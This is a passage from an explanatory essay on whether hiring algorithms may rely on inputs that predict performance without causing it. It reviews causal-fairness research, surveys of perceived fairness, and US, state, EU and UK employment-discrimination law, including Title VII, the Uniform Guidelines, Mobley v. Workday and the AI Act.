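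Silva argues more convincingly that the loss may be partly illusory. If staff from group B do worse because managers give them less help, a counterfactually fair score will predict their recorded performance less accurately, but that record is a poor measure of their ability. Silva admits that accepting such people into an unchanged organisation may set them up to fail, and thinks institutions should share that risk. A firm could do this by giving new hires better support or an easy transfer to another team.

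Other researchers have looked for causal criteria that sacrifice less of a decision's benefit. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, require only that people who would benefit equally from a decision have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their group. They prove that a policy can meet this standard while doing as much good as possible. In their example of cancer surgery, however, the best policy's treatment rate is 50 percentage points lower for women than for men, because the men are more severely ill. An employer that applied the standard to the expected value of each hire would come close to accepting prediction as a good enough reason to use an input.

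A year later, the same two researchers proposed measuring the cost of each path separately. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, calculate

reduction in the gap between groups / increase in prediction error

for removing each path from group to prediction. They applied this to US census data from 2018, with salary as the outcome. Removing the direct effect of sex reduced the gap between men and women most for each unit of accuracy lost. Removing the effect that ran through education, family status and work cost the most accuracy. An employer could use the same calculation to find a cheap improvement before considering an expensive one. But some of the "error" in the census example may come from failing to reproduce pay discrimination, which is hardly a cost.

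The lottery result is a strong reason for an employer not to adopt counterfactual fairness as a strict rule for hiring. But the employer still needs the causal graph to see that the typing test favours people who know the software, and that deleting names won't repair biased references.

### Which inputs do people consider fair?

People seem to care more about whether an input is relevant than whether it causes the outcome. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial tool that helps judges decide whom to release on bail. Respondents rated ten of its inputs on a seven-point scale. The table shows how the 196 respondents recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks rated six of those inputs. The remaining ratings in each row were neutral.

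| Input | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Respondents also rated each input on eight properties. The odds that someone called an input fair were multiplied by 2.47 with each extra point on relevance, but by only 1.29 with each extra point on whether the input could cause the person to break bail. For someone undecided about an input, a three-point rise in relevance would therefore raise the chance of calling it fair from 50% to about 94%, while the same rise in the causal rating would raise it to about 68%.

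This comparison may understate how much causes matter, since people may call an input relevant partly because they think it causes the outcome. In an earlier pilot, respondents cited relevance as a reason in 74% of their answers and causation in more than 40%.

Inputs also seemed fairer if they were reliable or if people could choose to change them. The second preference is a problem for employers because inputs that people can easily change are often the easiest to game. Whether an input resulted from belonging to a protected group made no significant difference to how fair it seemed once the researchers accounted for the other properties.

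Respondents disagreed most about causes. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, their agreement on whether an input caused the outcome was below 0.5 for all ten inputs, and their agreement on whether group membership affected the input was below 0.2. Yet a single statistical model could use someone's ratings of the eight properties to predict, with about 88% accuracy, whether they would call an input fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way but disagree about the facts, and they hope better data could settle some of the disputes.

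That may be too hopeful, since "relevant for making this decision" can itself be a moral judgement. The figures also may not apply to hiring. Most respondents thought it unfair to use school records in bail decisions, but many would probably accept their use in job applications.

Newer studies of hiring address different questions. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) examines how fair it is to job candidates for an algorithm to make recommendations at all. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) concerns the process rather than the inputs. Its question matters for Kim's argument because, if applicants want a chance to contest decisions only so that employers correct mistakes, they have less reason to object to an unexplained input that is accurate.

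## What employment law requires of a predictive input

An employer may have to defend an input in court even if it thinks the input is fair. In the United States, the employer can often do this by showing that the input predicts performance, without showing why. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the employer must also show that using the input is proportionate.

Discrimination law rarely requires an employer to justify an input unless the input disadvantages a protected group. If every group installs new browsers at the same rate, an employer can reject applicants with old browsers without having to justify it.

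### How a disparate-impact claim works

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required workers who wanted its better jobs to have a high-school diploma and pass a general intelligence test. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that these requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than White ones, and the company had not shown that either was related to doing the job well. People without diplomas were already doing the work satisfactorily. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that this was no defence.

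Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

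The earlier firm with 80 vacancies hires about 53 people from group A and 27 from group B if it uses both the credential and the browser, but 40 from each if it uses only the credential. A rejected applicant from group B could use these figures to show that the browser causes the gap. The firm would reply that the browser improves its choices, since about 67 of its 80 hires are high types when it uses both inputs, compared with 64 when it uses only the credential. The applicant would then propose using the credential alone as the alternative, and the court would have to decide whether 64 high types are close enough to 67.

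That argument is harder to make about a model that turns a whole CV into 384 numbers. If a plaintiff shows that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, Title VII allows the court to treat the whole process as one practice, and the employer would then have to defend the entire model.

A balanced workforce doesn't excuse an unfair step in the selection process either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had promoted enough Black candidates overall, but the Supreme Court still allowed Black employees who had failed an initial test to challenge it.

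The rules differ for age and disability. In a disparate-impact case about age, the employer needs only to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and some federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring such claims. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers tests that screen out even one person because of a disability, so a plaintiff may not need to compare selection rates. The employer must then show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

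### Validation under the Uniform Guidelines

In 1978, four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how to measure a disparate impact and how to justify one. Under their four-fifths rule of thumb, an adverse-impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. A ratio above 0.8 can also count if the difference in selection rates is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if very few people are involved.

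The pymetrics models had a selection-rate ratio of 0.90 between Black and White applicants. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than half the time with 50 applicants in each group, but almost never with 10,000. With the larger sample, a plaintiff could argue that the gap matters even though it passes the four-fifths test.

An employer can justify a disparate impact with any of three kinds of validation:

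- Criterion validation uses data to show that the input predicts, or correlates significantly with, important elements of work behaviour.
- Content validation shows that the input is a representative sample of important parts of the job, like a typing test for a typist.
- Construct validation shows that the input measures a trait and that the trait is important for doing the job successfully.

Under criterion validation, an employer can rely on a correlation without explaining it. If call-centre staff with new browsers resolve more complaints, the employer could cite that correlation to defend using browser choice in hiring. Content validation wouldn't help, because installing a browser isn't part of the job. For construct validation, the employer would have to define initiative, show that the job requires it, and show that browser choice measures it. Construct validation is thus close to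 the looser standard for sorting inputs described earlier.

An incidental signal may not meet the conditions for criterion validation. The outcome has to matter to the job, although the Guidelines let employers use measures such as error rates, absences and length of service without a full job analysis. The correlation normally has to be significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.28 among 50 staff but only 0.02 among 10,000. The Guidelines therefore call for close review when a weak correlation from a large sample supports an input with a large adverse impact. They also caution against methods that exploit chance patterns.

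An employer's defence can also fail because of the ratings it uses as outcomes. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill had compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of their staff. The Supreme Court rejected the study partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging.

Kim and other scholars think correlation alone shouldn't be enough. But Title VII gives no special protection to a causal-only rule. Duke Power believed its requirements would improve the quality of its workforce, and it lost because it had no evidence that they did.

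### Correcting a score for group membership

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, and an accurate prediction doesn't excuse it. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that the generalisation was true and still held the policy unlawful. An employer therefore couldn't justify using race or sex in hiring by showing that it was the best predictor in its data.

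Title VII also limits how an employer can repair an unfair input. Since 1991, it has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't add points to a test score to correct for one group's unfamiliarity with the software. The prohibition probably also rules out the earlier plan of hiring people with only the credential if they belong to group B and rejecting them if they belong to group A.

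Deleting an input to improve selection rates can expose an employer to a disparate-treatment claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact case. The Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

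An employer that compares inputs before launch therefore faces less legal risk than one that rescores applicants after seeing who passed. But the Office of Legal Counsel goes further than *Ricci*. It argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, vendors who remove inputs until the selection rates pass could be breaking the law. An employer can reduce the risk by recording a reason unrelated to group rates, such as a finding that the input added no accuracy at other sites.

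Pope and Sydnor's method of neutralising group membership is harder to classify. It gives applicants with the same record the same score, so it doesn't adjust anyone's result in the usual sense. But the employer still uses race or sex to set the weights, which a court might object to.

### The federal position in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rules, but they remain law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies not to enforce laws against practices whose discriminatory effects are often unintended, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The office of Rep. Bobby Scott, a Democrat, cites reports from September 2025 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII against private employers, would end investigations of charges based solely on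 disparate impact.

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told the EEOC that its approach to disparate impact, including the Guidelines, was unconstitutional. The office's main objection is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will base decisions on race. It would use disparate impact only to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer would have to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.

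An employer would then need only a plausible connection between the input and the job, not a validation study or a causal explanation. For an input as odd as a browser, a correlation could presumably establish that connection. The firm with 80 vacancies could also keep using the browser to make three more good hires, because the office would reject any alternative that is less effective or more expensive.

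This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a diploma requirement and a general intelligence test. The office replies that there was a serious risk Duke Power meant to discriminate, because it had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court decided the case on the basis that there was no such intent, and the 1991 amendments require the employer to prove that a practice is job-related. A 2015 decision that gave defendants leeway to explain their policies supports the office better, although that case was about housing.

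The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Private applicants can still sue under Title VII, and courts may reject the office's reading. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, disagrees with that reading. Her *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) argues that any screening device should still be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

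The Guidelines may not last much longer. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing them, effective January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The proposal had gone to the White House for review by October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has also revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

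Withdrawing the Guidelines would take away the accepted method of proving business necessity, but employers would still have to prove it. Ogletree Deakins considers it unsettled whether courts will keep using the same validation principles. Courts probably will to some extent, since judges have relied on these principles for decades and would otherwise have to invent their own. The firm advises employers to keep their validation records and warns that destroying them could deprive an employer of its best evidence.

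### State laws

Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in hiring, effective January 1, 2026. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, or use ZIP codes as a proxy for one. They must also tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The new provision contains no explicit exception for inputs that predict performance, so relying on one would be risky. An employer that wants to reduce resignations caused by long commutes would be safer asking applicants about their travel time than giving the model their ZIP codes.

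Under California's 2025 regulations, an input isn't unlawful merely because it is a proxy for a protected trait. If the input has an adverse impact, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, meaning that the business needs it to operate safely and efficiently and that it actually serves its purpose. A correlation can help prove that an input serves its purpose, but it is weaker evidence that the business needs the input. Courts may also consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well and how recently it did so, and how it responded to the results. California's rules on selection have long adopted the 1978 Guidelines by reference, so the federal withdrawal may matter less there.

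In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI that would require employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They would also have to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision and a chance to correct wrong data. An employer could give the applicant's browser as a reason, since the law doesn't require the reason to be a cause of good performance. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026, and then worked on a narrower replacement, so employers hiring in Colorado will need to check which version applies.

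New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits compare selection rates between groups but don't test whether a tool predicts job performance, so a company can pass with one that doesn't.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known American lawsuit over screening software has not yet tested any of these defences. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections by employers that used its platform. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the rejections often came within minutes. The claims cover race, sex, age and disability. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected with Workday's tools over the relevant period.

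On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the recent additions to the lawsuit against Workday proceed. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws don't apply when people outside the state seek jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed because Workday allegedly took part in the conduct from its California headquarters. An employer in another state could therefore see its vendor sued under California's stricter rules. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

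The disability ruling matters most for predictive inputs. Lin refused to dismiss the plaintiffs' claim that the software rejects people based on "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. If the claim succeeds at trial, a vendor would need evidence that gaps matter for the particular job.

At this stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true. Lin has not found that Workday's software uses employment gaps, that it scores any group lower, or that its scores fail to predict performance. Claims Journal quotes Workday as denying that its tools make hiring decisions and saying that they look "only at job qualifications". It is also unclear how a vendor would prove business necessity for thousands of different jobs, or whether each employer would have to prove it for its own jobs.

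### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In European law, the equivalent of disparate impact is called indirect discrimination. Under EU directives, an employer whose neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage must show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The UK's Equality Act 2010 requires the criterion to be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

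Hiring productive people is a legitimate aim, and evidence that an input predicts performance helps to show that using it is an appropriate means. The employer must also show that it couldn't achieve nearly the same result in a less harmful way. In the example with 80 vacancies, a British tribunal would weigh three extra good hires against the 13 jobs that group B loses. Using the browser as an input would probably fail that comparison, even though an American court that required any alternative to be equally effective might allow it.

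The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes required employers to show that a pay criterion is linked to the work. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), a Danish company paid supplements for criteria such as training and seniority, and women earned less on average. Staff couldn't tell how the company applied its criteria, so the Court made it prove that its pay system did not discriminate. The company could justify rewarding training by showing that it was important for an employee's specific tasks. The Court was more lenient about seniority, because experience generally helps people do their work better. In *Cadman* (2006), it confirmed that employers don't usually have to justify paying for length of service, unless a worker raises serious doubts about whether that criterion is appropriate for the job.

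That exception rests on a common-sense causal explanation, which glasses and browsers lack. It also gives experience rather more credit than the evidence supports, since Sackett's team estimated the revised validity of experience at only 0.07.

In Britain, applicants don't have to explain why an input hurts their group. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a test that civil servants had to pass for promotion. The pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was about 40% of the White candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants needed to prove only the disadvantage and its connection with the test. An employer that uses an unexplained correlation could then have to justify using it.

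A causal input can also fail the legal test. In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), the employer began requiring a law degree for the top grade of a legal adviser's job, and an adviser close to retirement had no time to earn one. The Supreme Court treated this as indirect age discrimination unless the employer could justify it. Wanting well-qualified staff was legitimate, but the employer also had to show that requiring the degree from existing staff was a reasonably necessary way to get them.

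The rules on direct discrimination are stricter. In both the EU and the UK, an employer generally cannot defend using a protected trait by showing that it predicts accurately, although employers can sometimes justify direct age discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down a rule that had let insurers charge men and women different prices on the basis of accurate statistics. Choosing a proxy because of the group it picks out can also count as direct discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put meters out of reach only in mainly Roma districts, and the Court held that this could be direct discrimination if ethnic origin was the reason.

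The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply whether or not anyone sues. It classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Vendors must examine their data for bias, document the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is being used. A rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of this requires inputs to be causal, but few employers would want to explain a rejection by citing an applicant's outdated browser.

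These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for hiring systems. An employer should confirm that the amendment is in force before relying on the later date. Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act.

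### Evidence for a correlational input

Suppose an employer wants to keep applicants' browsers as an input to its hiring model, even though one group is less likely to have a new browser. The table shows what the employer would need to defend that choice.

| Law | Is prediction enough? | Evidence the employer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, in court | Often | A significant correlation with an important, unbiased outcome, and figures showing that alternatives with less impact work less well |
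| Title VII, as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it | Yes | A plausible connection with the job |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Perhaps, if the input reflects something the job requires | Evidence for the particular job, and a check that the input doesn't stand in for illness |
| Illinois | Uncertain | Selection rates for each group, notice to applicants, and proof that the model doesn't use ZIP codes as a group proxy |
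| California | Not by itself | Proof that the business needs the input and that it works, with recent bias tests |
| European Union | Not by itself | Proof that the input predicts performance and that no less harmful method would do, ideally with a link to specific tasks |
| United Kingdom | Not by itself | The same proof of need, and a benefit large enough to outweigh the harm to the group |

An employer that hires in several of these places could build one file to cover them all. It should contain the definition of the outcome, results from staff who were not in the training data, validity and selection rates for each group, and the model's performance without the disputed input. The employer should do this work before launch and under a lawyer's direction, since its candid analysis could otherwise be used as evidence against it.

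Many incidental signals would fail the first test. If the true correlation between an applicant's browser and job performance is 0.10, the employer would need performance records for nearly 800 staff to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation. Most employers, unlike a large call-centre company, don't have that many people in one job.
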